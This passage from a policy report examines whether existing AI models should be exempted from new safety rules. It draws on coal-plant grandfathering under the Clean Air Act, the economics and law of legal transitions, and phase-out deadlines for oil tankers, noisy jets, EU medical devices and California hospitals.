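Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. An owner with one plant of each kind saves money by using the exempt one more, because running a scrubber takes electricity and chemicals. An AI developer could similarly send more of its users' requests to an exempt model.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) were less sure that the exemption delayed retirement. Their preliminary draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, looked at counties that failed federal air-quality standards, where new plants face the toughest rules and old ones should therefore be most worth keeping. Plants in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar plants elsewhere, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The pattern was weaker where much of the rest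 of the state had also failed and owners could not easily build a replacement nearby under lighter rules. That difference fits the theory, but Bushnell and Wolfram called their evidence on retirements "intriguing, but not conclusive".

Results in other industries are mixed. According to Stavins, Becker and Henderson found that exemptions kept otherwise unprofitable chemical plants in business. Arik Levinson looked for older equipment in commercial printing and paint manufacturing and found no significant difference between states with and without exemptions.

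Together, these studies make it likely that exemptions delay replacement where compliance is a large part of the cost of a new unit. Pollution control was a large part of the cost of coal plants, at 20% to 27% of total capital costs. In the example of Alder and Cedar, compliance is 19% of the cost of the new model at 50 trillion tokens and about 2% at 500 trillion.

### Whether the exemption made pollution worse

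The studies disagree more about emissions than about age. Nelson and his colleagues found that the extra years had no statistically significant effect on sulphur dioxide emissions. Stavins, drawing on other research, suggests this may be because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a slightly older plant may not have been any dirtier. But he also quotes a 1988 study of similar data by Maloney and Brady, which concluded that delayed retirement had been "detrimental to the improvement of the environment".

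In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) built a model in which the owner of each boiler decides every year whether to scrap it, what kind of boiler to replace it with, whether to add a scrubber and which coal to burn. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87% of them were exempt from the 1970 standards for new plants. He then changed the law in the model and recalculated.

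In his model, ending the exemption in 1985 led owners to scrap 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulphur dioxide emissions were 60% lower than under the actual law. When he instead kept the exemption and made the standards for new boilers 10% stricter, owners of exempt boilers kept them longer, as the theory predicts. Emissions still fell by 10% after ten years, because most of the new boilers that owners decided against were coal-fired. Simpler models don't capture this effect because they leave out the choice of fuel.

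These results can both be true because the researchers made different comparisons. Nelson and his colleagues estimated that emissions would have been 34.6% higher with no regulation, so a rule with an exemption was much better than no rule. Heutel got his 60% figure by comparing a rule that has an exemption with the same rule applied to everyone. For coal plants, there is little good evidence that the exemption made the air dirtier than it would have been without a law, but fairly strong evidence that it prevented much of what the law could have achieved.

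The dollar value of the damage is much less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the additional sulphur dioxide does up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, but their 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion. The estimated effect on retirement changed far less, from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, so it deserves more weight than either dollar figure.

An exemption can also direct effort to the wrong place. Stavins cites an analysis of small, clean gas turbines that supply both heat and power. New Source Review required extra controls on them that cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, at least 25 times what removing a ton at existing plants would have cost. AI regulators could make the same mistake if they kept adding tests for new models while older ones lacked basic security.

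Enforcing the limits of an exemption can discourage investment. In the late 1990s, the government began to pursue utilities that it suspected of disguising major modifications as routine maintenance. Bushnell and Wolfram compared coal plants that had no scrubbers, and so were at risk from enforcement, with plants that already had them. In one specification in their draft, the plants at risk cut capital spending by 6.1% relative to the others. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), confirms a reduction in investment but finds no discernible effect on emissions. Utilities had warned that enforcement would make old plants less efficient, but the draft found no sign of that.

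### What wore the advantage down

Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced the value of the coal exemption in stages, rather than ending it with a single reform. They made old plants more expensive to run, and cheap gas then made those plants easier to replace.

In 1990, Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and required owners to hold a tradable permit for each ton. The requirement applied to the largest coal plants from 1995 and to the rest of the major ones from 2000. An extra ton then cost the same from an old boiler as from a new one. Owners of existing plants got free permits based on how much fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987, but they kept receiving them after closing a plant, so they had no reason to keep one open just to collect permits. A legislature that wants to compensate owners without delaying retirement could do the same.

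The cap narrowed the gap between old and new plants but did not close it. New boilers still needed scrubbers, but an old plant could switch to coal with less sulphur or buy permits. The pressure on old plants to cut emissions also depended on the price of a permit, which ranged from $860 a ton down to one cent. Bialek-Gregory and her colleagues conclude that the exemption still had strong effects long after Congress passed it, despite the cap and other, stricter rules that followed.

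A second measure, a retrofit duty to reduce haze in national parks, was one that Congress had included in the 1977 amendments. It applied to large plants that had started operating between August 1962 and August 1977, so it did not cover the oldest plants. The EPA did not issue its main rule on regional haze until 1999, when the youngest of the covered plants were over twenty years old.

The mercury standards that the EPA issued in December 2011 were more direct because they covered existing coal units as well as new ones, with a general deadline in 2015. GAO's *EPA Regulations and Electricity* (2012) listed them among four regulations that might lead power companies to retrofit or retire some coal units.

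Gas was becoming cheap at about the same time, which lowered the cost of replacing an old coal unit just as the mercury standards raised the cost of keeping one. Both changes gave owners a reason to close old units, so it is hard to say how many closures each caused. A later GAO report noted that coal capacity might decline because companies were expected to retire more of it than they built.

The federal government has since reversed some of this. In April 2025, President Trump gave dozens of coal plants two extra years, until July 2029, to meet mercury standards tightened in 2024, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed the tightening, leaving the earlier limits in place. In May 2025, the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before its owner was due to close it. The EPA also proposed in 2025 to repeal its carbon standards for power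 plants. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in its comments on that proposal that the agency had probably overestimated how affordable carbon capture would be, especially for existing plants far from any storage site.

These reversals show a weakness in leaving an exemption without an end date and relying on later rules to reduce its effect. Each later rule needs its own political majority, and a new government can weaken each one separately.

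### How long AI models stay in service

Stavins expects the old-plant effect to be worst for equipment that lasts a long time and becomes obsolete slowly. Coal boilers fit that description, but hosted AI models, which the developer runs and customers use over the internet, become obsolete quickly. Their weights never wear out, but newer models soon do the same work better or more cheaply, and the computers that serve an old model could be serving a new one.

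Hosted models often last less than two years, according to AI companies' announcements. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, after 16 months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its paid service for software developers in July 2025, less than five months after release, though some ChatGPT subscribers could still use it. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after 21 months, but kept it available to developers.

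Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Well before then, Anthropic retired the first and OpenAI removed the second from ChatGPT, which suggests that the extra time mattered little compared with the advantages of moving users to newer models. But two famous models from two rich companies are weak evidence. A smaller developer without a successor ready might keep an exempt model in use for much longer.

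Retirement isn't always final. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back. A drafter who relies on models being retired quickly should state whether a model that returns to service keeps its exemption.

Products built on AI models may last longer than the models. An employer that has connected a hiring tool to its personnel records may keep it for many years. The EU's open-ended exemption covers such tools, so the short lives of hosted models are weak evidence of how long the exemption will last.

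Retirement dates also don't show whether a replacement will do less harm. A new coal plant with a scrubber is plainly cleaner than an old one without, but a new AI model may be more capable of helping with an attack than its predecessor, even if it is better tested and better guarded. If so, keeping an old, weaker model in service for another year may not add to the danger. The exemption does most harm when the old model is about as capable as the new ones, as Alder is in the example, or turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought.

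Open-weight models are the clearest exception to quick retirement, since the developer can't recall the copies. Each user decides whether to keep the model, comparing the cost of running a free copy with the price of something newer. Some will keep it because it is cheap, others because they have adapted it to their work or because it lacks the safeguards of later models. An exemption for such a model could therefore matter for as long as anyone keeps a copy, though what a law can usefully require of the developer after release is a separate problem.

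## Deciding how much protection existing models should get

Economists and lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether legislators should give any relief to people who acted under an old rule. They argued mostly about taxes, factories and land, but their reasoning applies fairly well to AI. By that reasoning, the case for exempting existing models is weak for duties such as monitoring and security, and stronger where compliance would mean retraining the model.

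### The case against any relief

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that a new law is a business risk like any other, and that companies should normally bear it. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the reasoning with floods. If the government compensates flooded owners, they build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits from dry years while the government covers their flood losses. Without compensation, they build less where floods are likely and insure what they do build.

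Relief from a new law has a similar effect. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical exempt model, is deciding in 2026 whether to keep good records of its training data and plan for secure storage of the weights. If it expects the coming law to cover Alder, it has a reason to do both while they are cheap. If it expects an exemption for models already on the market, it has a reason to skip them and release Alder early. Adler notes in *Legal Transitions* that Kaplow's argument might even justify applying a good rule to past conduct.

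Kaplow's conclusion depends on the rule being a good one. He points out that an endless delay would be ideal for a harmful rule and absurd for a valuable one. AI legislators can't be sure whether their rule will be harmful or valuable, because the tests they want to require are still developing. But a bad rule would hurt the developer of Birch, Alder's newer rival, as much as it would hurt Alder's developer. Doubt about a rule is therefore a reason to make it lighter for everyone, and only a weak reason to exempt Alder.

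Kaplow also assumes that companies can insure against legal change or spread the risk. Shavell agreed in 2008 that private insurance made government relief unnecessary, but his 2014 paper, *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argued that such insurance is largely unavailable, so gentler legal change is often better. Kaplow answers that a large company with many shareholders hardly needs insurance, because each shareholder bears only a small part of any loss. That is true of the biggest AI developers, but not of a start-up with one model.

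### When changing the old model costs more than it gains

Shavell defends some exemptions on grounds of cost, as in his example of the factory with a five-year-old scrubber. His general rule is that an owner should keep an old precaution if

C + T − M − S > (p₀ − p₁) × H

C is the price of the new precaution, and T is the cost of switching to it, such as removing old equipment. M is what the owner would spend to maintain the old precaution, and S is what the old precaution would fetch if sold. On the right, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident with the old and new precautions, and H is the harm an accident would do.

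In one of his examples, the old device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm. A new device costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 5%, which saves $14,000 in expected harm, so the owner should keep the old one. In another, the harm is $900,000, and a $22,000 device lowers the chance from 7% to 4%. That saves $27,000, so the owner should switch. If removing the old device costs another $8,000, the total rises to $30,000 and the exemption makes sense again. If the factory is closed for renovation anyway and removal costs only $1,000, the total is $23,000 and the owner should still switch.

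This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. Shavell would give no exemption from a rule on how often to inspect a tank for leaks, because an inspection costs the same whether the tank is old or new. Many AI duties resemble inspections. Watching for misuse, reporting incidents and controlling who can access the weights cost about as much each month for Alder as for Birch. Outside evaluators can also test a finished model for about the same price before or after release. A duty to remove dangerous material from the training data is different, because Alder's developer might have to retrain the model to comply.

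In Shavell's example, the factory already had a scrubber, so a new one would add only its improvement over the old one. If the owner had taken no earlier precaution, a new one would bring its full benefit, and only the extra cost of fitting it late could justify an exemption. The same applies to Alder if its developer never tested it.

Shavell replies to Kaplow's point about incentives that when a regulator tells a firm which scrubber to install, the firm has no choice that the prospect of an exemption could distort. He concedes in a footnote that regulators leave some behavior uncontrolled and that an exemption could affect it. Before the first law on frontier models, regulators control almost none of a developer's safety work. Kaplow's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for power plants, where regulators had already set standards.

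Legislators could avoid the question by making developers pay for whatever harm their models cause, regardless of fault. Shavell shows that each owner would then decide for itself whether switching is worth the cost, and nobody would need an exemption. But this works only if the developer can pay, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

### Why relief should be narrow

Shavell is more sympathetic to exemptions than Kaplow, but even he objects to the open-ended exemption for coal plants. Maintenance costs rise each year as a plant ages, and pollution controls improve, so the case for leaving the plant alone weakens with time. He would limit the exemption's duration or make owners produce evidence for continuing it. He accepts a permanent exemption for a house that stands 30 feet from the road when a new rule requires 50, because moving the house will always be expensive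 and the main benefit would be a better view.

Alder is more like the coal plant. Methods of testing and protecting models improve quickly, and attackers may find new uses for an old model. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them.

Legislators can narrow relief by limiting it to the duties that are expensive to meet late, or by giving developers more time instead of an exemption. In *Retroactivity Revisited*, Graetz, a tax scholar whose work began this debate, generally prefers delayed or phased-in rules to grandfathering.

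Drafters can also ease the rule for new models and give less relief to old ones. In the earlier example, duties costing $0.80 per million tokens led the developer to keep Alder instead of replacing it with Cedar. If the duties had cost $0.40, Cedar would have been cheaper and the developer would have switched, even with Alder fully exempt. Drafters can easily miss this option if they set the strictest sensible standard for new models before considering old ones.

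### Five arguments for more generous relief

Developers can argue that they spent heavily on a product that was lawful at the time, and that changing the rules afterwards makes every later investment riskier. The US Supreme Court has said that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted", and that confidence in the law encourages creative work. Kaplow argues that relying on expectations is circular. People expect relief only if governments usually give it, so their expectations cannot determine whether governments should. Shavell argues that discouraging some investment may be no loss, because a company that meets a safety standard doesn't pay for the harm that remains and so tends to do too much of the risky activity.

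A company's claim that it relied on an exemption is stronger when the government made a specific promise. A company that launched a hiring tool under the EU's open-ended exemption can cite the text of the law. Alder's developer could not have done that if the exemption had been only a rumor. Legislatures therefore have good reason not to promise exemptions that a later legislature will want to end.

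A second argument is that the developer needs time to earn back the cost of training. That money is already spent, so it is irrelevant to whether testing Alder is worthwhile now. But the chance to recover it affects fairness and whether developers will invest again. A period of relief long enough to recover a reasonable part of the investment addresses both concerns.

Smaller developers have a better case for an exemption, because they may be unable to pay for testing at short notice. But an exemption based on a model's age also helps the largest companies, and it does nothing for a small company that releases a model a month after the cut-off. Legislators who want to protect small developers can give them more time or lighter duties, whatever the age of their models.

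Customers may suffer most from a sudden end to an exemption. A hospital that has built and carefully checked software that runs on Alder would have to repeat that work if the developer withdrew the model instead of complying, even though the hospital didn't choose to leave Alder untested. But developers already retire hosted models within a couple of years for commercial reasons, so customers have to plan for replacement anyway. They need reasonable notice, and perhaps a longer period for uses such as medicine where changing models is slow. A permanent exemption gives them little extra protection, because the developer can still withdraw the model at any time.

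The political argument for exemptions is the hardest to answer, because an exemption may win the votes that a law needs, and the coal evidence suggests that a law with an exemption can be much better than no law. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a discussion of Revesz and Lienke's history, describes the exemption for existing plants as a product of political compromise. But legislators who accept a permanent exemption may be unable to end it later. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan, 2003) reports that senators introduced two bills in 1998 to end the coal exemption, one of which gave plants ten years to comply. Both failed against opposition from electricity companies and their allies in Congress. Companies will also lobby to extend temporary exemptions, but they have to win a new vote to do so, whereas the owner of a permanently exempt plant only has to prevent one.

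### Penalizing a release and regulating continued service

US law poses fewer obstacles to ending an exemption than developers might hope, but it matters a great deal whether the new rule penalizes what a developer has already done or regulates what it does from now on.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). An employee sought damages under a 1991 act for workplace harassment that had happened before Congress passed it. The Court refused to apply the new damages to the earlier conduct. Under its test, a statute is retroactive if it takes away rights a person had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or adds duties to completed transactions. Courts presume that Congress didn't intend this unless it clearly said so.

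A rule can upset people's plans without being retroactive. The Court gave the example of a gambling ban that ruins someone who has started to build a casino. A statute is also not retroactive merely because it relies on earlier facts, so whether a law covers a model in 2028 can depend on how much computation its developer used in 2026.

If a legislature fined Alder's developer in 2028 for releasing the model untested in June 2027, when that was lawful, the fine would be retroactive. The Constitution's ban on retroactive penal laws could forbid the fine if it amounted to punishment. A law prohibiting anyone from serving an untested frontier model after 1 January 2028 would instead regulate what the developer does in 2028.

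It is harder to decide how much protection open-weight models should get. If Alder's developer had published the weights in 2027, a later law making it pay for harm done with other people's copies would impose new liability for a past act. A duty on companies that host those copies would apply to ongoing conduct, because they are still running the model.

A drafter should state plainly that a duty covers models already in service. In *Landgraf*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the words "take effect upon enactment" were not enough to make a statute's new damages apply to earlier conduct. An earlier version of the bill had included express retroactive provisions, and the Court thought that dropping them had probably helped the bill pass. Even clear wording leaves some risk, because due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary government action, requires a legitimate reason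 for applying a law retroactively. The Court noted that the reason for a rule about the future may not justify applying it to the past.

### Takings and the time to wind down

A developer could also claim that ending the exemption takes its property. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and courts sometimes treat a severe regulation as a taking. *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018) explains that courts usually weigh the character of the rule, the loss in value, and how much the rule interferes with the owner's investment expectations. The Supreme Court first asked whether those expectations were "distinct" and a year later whether they were "reasonable". The reasonableness test lets a government argue that the owner should have seen the rule coming.

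Governments usually win these cases. In 1887 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a Kansas alcohol producer whose business the state had banned, on the grounds that the state was preventing harm to the public. When the law professor Laurence Tribe argued for a coal company that federal climate rules were a taking, even Richard Epstein, who takes a very broad view of property rights, found the argument "wholly unconvincing". Serkin and Vandenbergh still think any one case is hard to predict, and that the threat of a claim can deter legislators.

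A takings claim against a duty to test Alder looks weak, because the developer would still have a valuable product. A ban on serving Alder would be more open to such a claim. For gas plants, Serkin and Vandenbergh propose announcing a strict rule long before it applies, so that owners can recover their investment in the meantime and cannot later claim surprise. If the legislature states in 2027 what exempt models must eventually do, it weakens takings claims developers might bring years later.

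Land law has a tested version of this. A non-conforming use is a land use that was lawful before a zoning rule and now breaks it, such as a scrapyard in a district newly zoned residential. Varadarajan recounts that planners expected these uses to disappear, but many prospered, partly because zoning kept competitors away. Cities then began to give owners a fixed period to recover their investment before they had to comply or close.

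Most US courts accept this if the period is reasonable. Some weigh the public benefit against the owner's loss, while others compare the period with the size of the investment. Periods run from a few months for some billboards to 50 or 60 years for very substantial buildings. A California court rejected a five-year period for a building with a useful life of 21 years. Missouri's highest court rejected the whole approach and so struck down a six-year period.

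Another California court observed that the owner has a near-monopoly during the period, which partly offsets the loss. Similarly, Alder's developer would save money that Birch's developer has to spend. If courts treated models like buildings, which they might not, the short commercial life of most hosted models would support a period of months or a few years rather than decades.

### The limits in EU law

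EU courts ask similar questions under two general principles. The first protects legitimate expectations, but a company normally has to show that an EU institution gave it precise and unconditional assurances. It cannot rely on rules staying the same when legislators are free to change them, and it has little claim if a careful business could have foreseen the change.

A provider would therefore probably struggle to argue that the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems binds future legislators. A written assurance from the Commission about a particular system would support a stronger claim.

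The second principle is proportionality, which requires a rule to be suitable for its purpose, go no further than necessary and impose no burden out of proportion to its benefit. Courts give legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions, but a drafter should still record why a lighter duty or a longer transition would not be enough. An immediate duty to retrain every old model would be much harder to defend than a duty to add filters within six months. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes applied to existing systems after only a few months, which suggests that its legislators see little difficulty in regulating continued service when the harm is serious.

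### Four questions for the drafter

The arguments and the legal limits lead to four questions, which a drafter should ask separately about each duty.

**Was the rule foreseeable when the developer released the model?** If so, the developer could have prepared, and its claim to protection is weak. Congress applied this idea in the 1970 Clean Air Act, which counted a plant as new if construction began after regulators *proposed* a standard, even if the standard was not yet final. According to Varadarajan, this was meant to stop a rush to build before the rule took effect. If the legislature had published its bill in January 2027 and used that date as the cut-off, Alder, released in June, would have counted as a new model.

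Only the extra cost of complying now, rather than at design time, supports special treatment for an old model. If evaluators charge the same $5 million before or after release, Alder has no better claim than Birch. If removing dangerous training data would have cost $2 million at design time but now requires a $300 million training run, Alder has a strong claim.

**How long will the model stay in use?** Suppose late compliance costs $50 million and reduces expected harm by $20 million a year. The benefits would match the cost after two and a half years, so compliance is worth requiring if Alder will run for five more years but not if it will run for one. Congress misjudged how long coal plants would last, so a drafter shouldn't rely on a developer's forecast. If the developer says it will retire Alder within a year, the legislature can limit the exemption to one year.

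**How severe is the harm?** If the expected harm in that example were ten times as great, compliance would pay for itself in three months. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe very precisely, so the calculation is more useful for comparing duties than for setting an exact period.

For Alder, the answers might lead to something like this:

| Duty | What matters most | Reasonable relief |
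|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and watch for misuse | Costs the same for old and new models | None |
| Arrange outside tests | Similar price, but evaluators may be busy | A few months |
| Move the weights to secure storage | Some extra cost; theft could do severe harm | Only the time the work takes |
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | May require training the model again | Exemption for a limited period, with other safeguards |

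The answers can conflict. Suppose retraining Alder is very expensive, but the model gives real help to people planning attacks and no filter reliably prevents it. Severity should then outweigh the cost. The developer should be allowed to withdraw Alder instead of retraining it, but not to keep it in service.

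## Setting a fixed compliance deadline

When a duty warrants some relief, a few more months or years are usually enough, and a drafter can provide them by setting a fixed deadline. Fixed deadlines are hard to keep because owners who are not ready will ask for more time, and governments often agree. Two US deadlines from 1990, for oil tankers and noisy jets, held almost exactly as Congress wrote them. But the European Union has postponed its deadline for medical devices more than once, as has California for hospital buildings.

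### A separate date for each oil tanker

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which had a single layer of steel between its oil and the sea, ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Congress required new tankers in US waters to have a second hull inside the first. It gave existing tankers deadlines between 1995 and 2015 to comply, depending on their age, size and design.

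An expert review, the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), sets out the schedule year by year. A single-hull ship had to stop carrying oil in US waters when it reached these ages:

| Year | 5,000–14,999 gross tons | 15,000–29,999 gross tons | 30,000 gross tons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 40 years | 40 years | 28 years |
| 2000 | 35 years | 30 years | 23 years |
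| 2005 | 25 years | 25 years | 23 years |

Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume. A ship with double sides or a double bottom, but not both, got five more years. The U.S. Code also sets final dates that apply regardless of a ship's age: 1 January 2010 for single-hulled ships and 1 January 2015 for ships with only one of these protections. Until 2015, Congress let older ships keep unloading at certain offshore sites.

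The schedule removed the oldest and largest single-hull tankers first and spread the cost of replacing the fleet over twenty years. *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014), by the US ocean agency NOAA, says that converting these ships is difficult and that retiring them faster would have badly disrupted world shipping.

The Coast Guard made each ship's deadline clear to its owner by writing it on the ship's inspection papers, and it inspected every ship at least once a year. As of April 2000, the Coast Guard had not found any ship carrying oil past its deadline, according to GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000).

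Some owners did postpone their deadlines by converting cargo tanks into ballast water tanks, which don't count toward gross tonnage. This worked because larger ships had earlier deadlines. One ship went from 35,589 gross tons to 29,910, just below the 30,000 threshold, and gained three years. Sixteen ships and barges had gained time this way, up to 12 years in some cases, when Congress ended the practice in 1997. Other owners asked whether they could get the extra five years by adding only double sides. Under the Code of Federal Regulations they could not, because a ship's deadline depends on the hull it had on 18 August 1990, the day the act became law.

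A drafter who gives AI models different deadlines should fix each model's category in the same way. Otherwise a developer could, for example, hold a model's user count just under a threshold to get a later deadline.

Congress also wanted some protection while the old ships were still sailing, so it gave the Coast Guard one year to require whatever interim measures were feasible. The Coast Guard issued a rule on emergency equipment in 1994 and one on safer operation in 1996. In January 1997, two years after the phase-out began, it decided that no structural change was feasible.

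Most tankers calling at US ports had double hulls years before the last deadline, but the long schedule let some single-hull tankers keep operating. In 2004 one of them, the *Athos I*, hit an underwater anchor on its way up the Delaware River, and over 263,000 gallons of oil leaked out. The benefits of the phase-out are harder to measure. US waters had no spill of more than 1 million gallons from 1991 to 1995, but the National Research Council concluded that the phase-out had started too late to explain this. The council's theoretical analysis suggested that replacing a single-hull fleet with double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings.

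The deadline held mainly because oil could still move without the old ships. About 3,000 tankers competed in the world market, and from 1993 an international agreement required new ones to have double hulls or an approved equivalent. Congress had banned the old ships from US trade but hadn't required owners to scrap them, so owners could use them elsewhere for a while. Only US-built ships may carry cargo between US ports, and in 2000 there were more of these than the trade needed. Most of the 22 domestic companies that GAO contacted planned to take their ships out of service at the deadline.

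The American Waterways Operators, a trade association for barge and tug companies, later praised the arrangement and said it had let the companies plan multi-billion-dollar investments, according to WorkBoat's *AWO says single hull phaseout was a success*.

### A rising share of each airline's jets

Also in 1990, Congress gave airlines until 31 December 1999 to stop flying "Stage 2" jets, which met a noise standard from 1969 but not the stricter "Stage 3" standard from 1977. The stricter standard had previously applied only to new aircraft. The deadline covered jets over 75,000 pounds, and the US fleet had 2,372 Stage 2 jets of that size, according to GAO's *Aviation and the Environment* (2001).

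The Federal Aviation Administration set interim targets and let each airline choose how to meet them. An airline could either cut its Stage 2 jets to a set share of their original number or raise the share of Stage 3 jets in its fleet.

| By the end of | Stage 2 jets, as a share of the starting number | Or Stage 3 jets, as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | At most 75% | At least 55% |
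| 1996 | At most 50% | At least 65% |
| 1998 | At most 25% | At least 75% |
| 1999 | None | All |

The choice helped airlines with old fleets. In 1995, 78% of Southwest's jets were Stage 3 but only 47% of TWA's were, according to the Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, a campaign group. TWA was below the 55% target, so it presumably relied on cutting its Stage 2 jets instead.

An airline that beat one target could count the surplus toward the next. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), an airline that expected to miss a target could seek a waiver, but it had to apply at least 120 days beforehand, with evidence that it had tried to comply. The waiver could last only until the next target date. Every airline had to report its progress each year, and lying in the report was a crime.

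Congress made waivers from the final deadline even harder to get. Under *49 USC 47528*, an airline qualified only if at least 85% of its fleet complied by July 1999 and it had firm orders to replace or modify the rest. No waiver could last beyond 2003. The government granted none, and all 221 operators met the deadline. In November 1999 Congress kept the ban on commercial flights but allowed owners to fly Stage 2 jets without paying passengers or cargo in order to sell, scrap or modify them.

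Airlines managed this partly because, instead of buying new aircraft, they could fit old engines with hushkits, which reduced the noise just enough to pass. GAO estimated that compliance cost the airlines between $3.8 billion and $4.9 billion in 2000 dollars. Earlier forecasts had ranged from $17 million to $175 billion. The highest came from the airlines' trade association and included the cost of expanding the fleet, which airlines would have paid anyway. Drafters should check whether early estimates of the cost of an AI deadline also include spending that would happen anyway.

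The number of people living with aircraft noise above the official limit for homes fell from 2.7 million in 1990 to about 440,000 in 2000. It would probably have fallen further if airlines had replaced more of their jets instead of retrofitting them. A Boeing 727 with hushkits was only about 2 decibels quieter than the standard required, while the newer 757 was up to 20 decibels quieter. By 2001 some airports were asking airlines to retire the modified jets. An easy retrofit makes a deadline more likely to hold, but it may keep the worst products in use.

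Many airports had been imposing their own noise restrictions. The 1990 act also made new ones much harder to introduce, as airlines had wanted, which let them plan their fleets around one national date.

### Medical devices and the queue for certificates

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation required manufacturers to have many devices already on sale recertified under stricter rules by notified bodies, which are organisations that governments authorise to check products. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but legislators postponed it by a year during the pandemic, according to rapath's unofficial guide, *Transitional provisions & timelines*. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest.

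About a year before that deadline, an estimated 23,000 devices had not moved to the new rules, according to *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (Huntington, 2023). Stella Kyriakides, the EU's health commissioner, blamed the pandemic, shortages of raw materials after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a lack of capacity at the notified bodies. If legislators had kept the date, hospitals could have lost devices they could not quickly replace.

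Legislators gave manufacturers until 31 December 2027 for higher-risk devices and 31 December 2028 for the rest. These deadlines applied only to manufacturers that had started the process, according to the Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*. By May 2024, a manufacturer needed a quality management system that met the new rules and had to have applied for certification. By September 2024, it also needed a signed agreement with a notified body.

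These conditions were sensible, but they would have been more useful in 2017. The original schedule set no deadline for manufacturers to join the queue, so many could wait, and the notified bodies could not tell how much work was coming.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules again. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify them. An evaluation had found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026). The Council of the EU reported that member states began going through the proposal article by article in March 2026 and that the European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027. Legislators may therefore still be negotiating when the first extended deadline arrives in December 2027, so manufacturers who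 are behind have a reason to hope for more time.

### California's hospitals

The Northridge earthquake damaged several hospitals around Los Angeles in January 1994, and later that year California passed SB 1953. Hospitals had to submit plans by 2001 and secure essential equipment by 2002. By 2008, they had to stop treating inpatients in any building at serious risk of collapse. By 2030, every building they use for inpatient care must be able to keep working after a strong earthquake.

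About 40% of the state's hospital buildings were in the most dangerous category. The state gave many hospitals until 2013, and later laws extended the deadline for some to 2015, 2020 and finally 2025. State officials also reassessed buildings with a better method and moved many into a safer category. The law eventually led hospitals to strengthen, replace or stop using most of the dangerous buildings, but many years late.

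The 2030 deadline has come under the same pressure. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2019 that meeting it would cost hospitals between $34 billion and $143 billion. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1432, which would have let hospitals in general seek more time, but signed AB 869, which offers up to three more years to certain small, rural and public district hospitals. Those decisions left the general deadline at 1 January 2030.

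California set interim steps, but the main deadline still did not hold. Hospitals had to pay for the retrofits themselves, and the benefit would appear only in an earthquake. The state's main threat was to close the buildings, which might have left nearby patients with nowhere else to go, so hospital managers knew that legislators would hesitate to carry it out.

### What the deadlines that held had in common

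| Deadline | What people could use instead | Who had to check compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers | Other ships, imports and pipelines | Coast Guard, during existing inspections | Held, with 17 individual extensions |
| Jets | New jets, or old ones with hushkits | Aviation regulator, from fleet reports | Held, with no final waivers |
| Medical devices | Often nothing soon enough | Too few notified bodies | Moved by more than three and a half years |
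| Hospitals | Few spare beds nearby | State reviewers, building by building | Moved repeatedly, by up to 17 years |

Four cases are too few to show exactly how much each factor mattered, but the availability of substitutes looks most important, because it determines whether a regulator can let a product leave the market. Congress could ban an old tanker without stopping the supply of oil, but neither the EU nor California could enforce its original deadline without risking harm to patients.

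Interim milestones helped the aviation regulator spot airlines that were falling behind, but California's experience suggests that milestones are not enough if nobody believes the final deadline will be enforced. Concentrated costs don't explain which deadlines succeeded either, since shipowners, airlines, device makers and hospitals all faced large bills and had good lobbyists. But airlines got protection from local rules in exchange, while hospitals got no comparable benefit. AI developers want Congress to limit state AI laws, and Congress could ask for a firm compliance date for existing models in return.

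Hosted AI models mostly resemble tankers, because customers can usually switch to a newer model, often from the same developer. AI built into medical equipment or a government benefits system is closer to the medical-device case, because the buyer may need a long time to replace and recheck it. The biggest worry for both is that too few organisations will be able to do the required tests, in which case developers could truthfully say that they were unable to comply.

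### Working out a date for existing models

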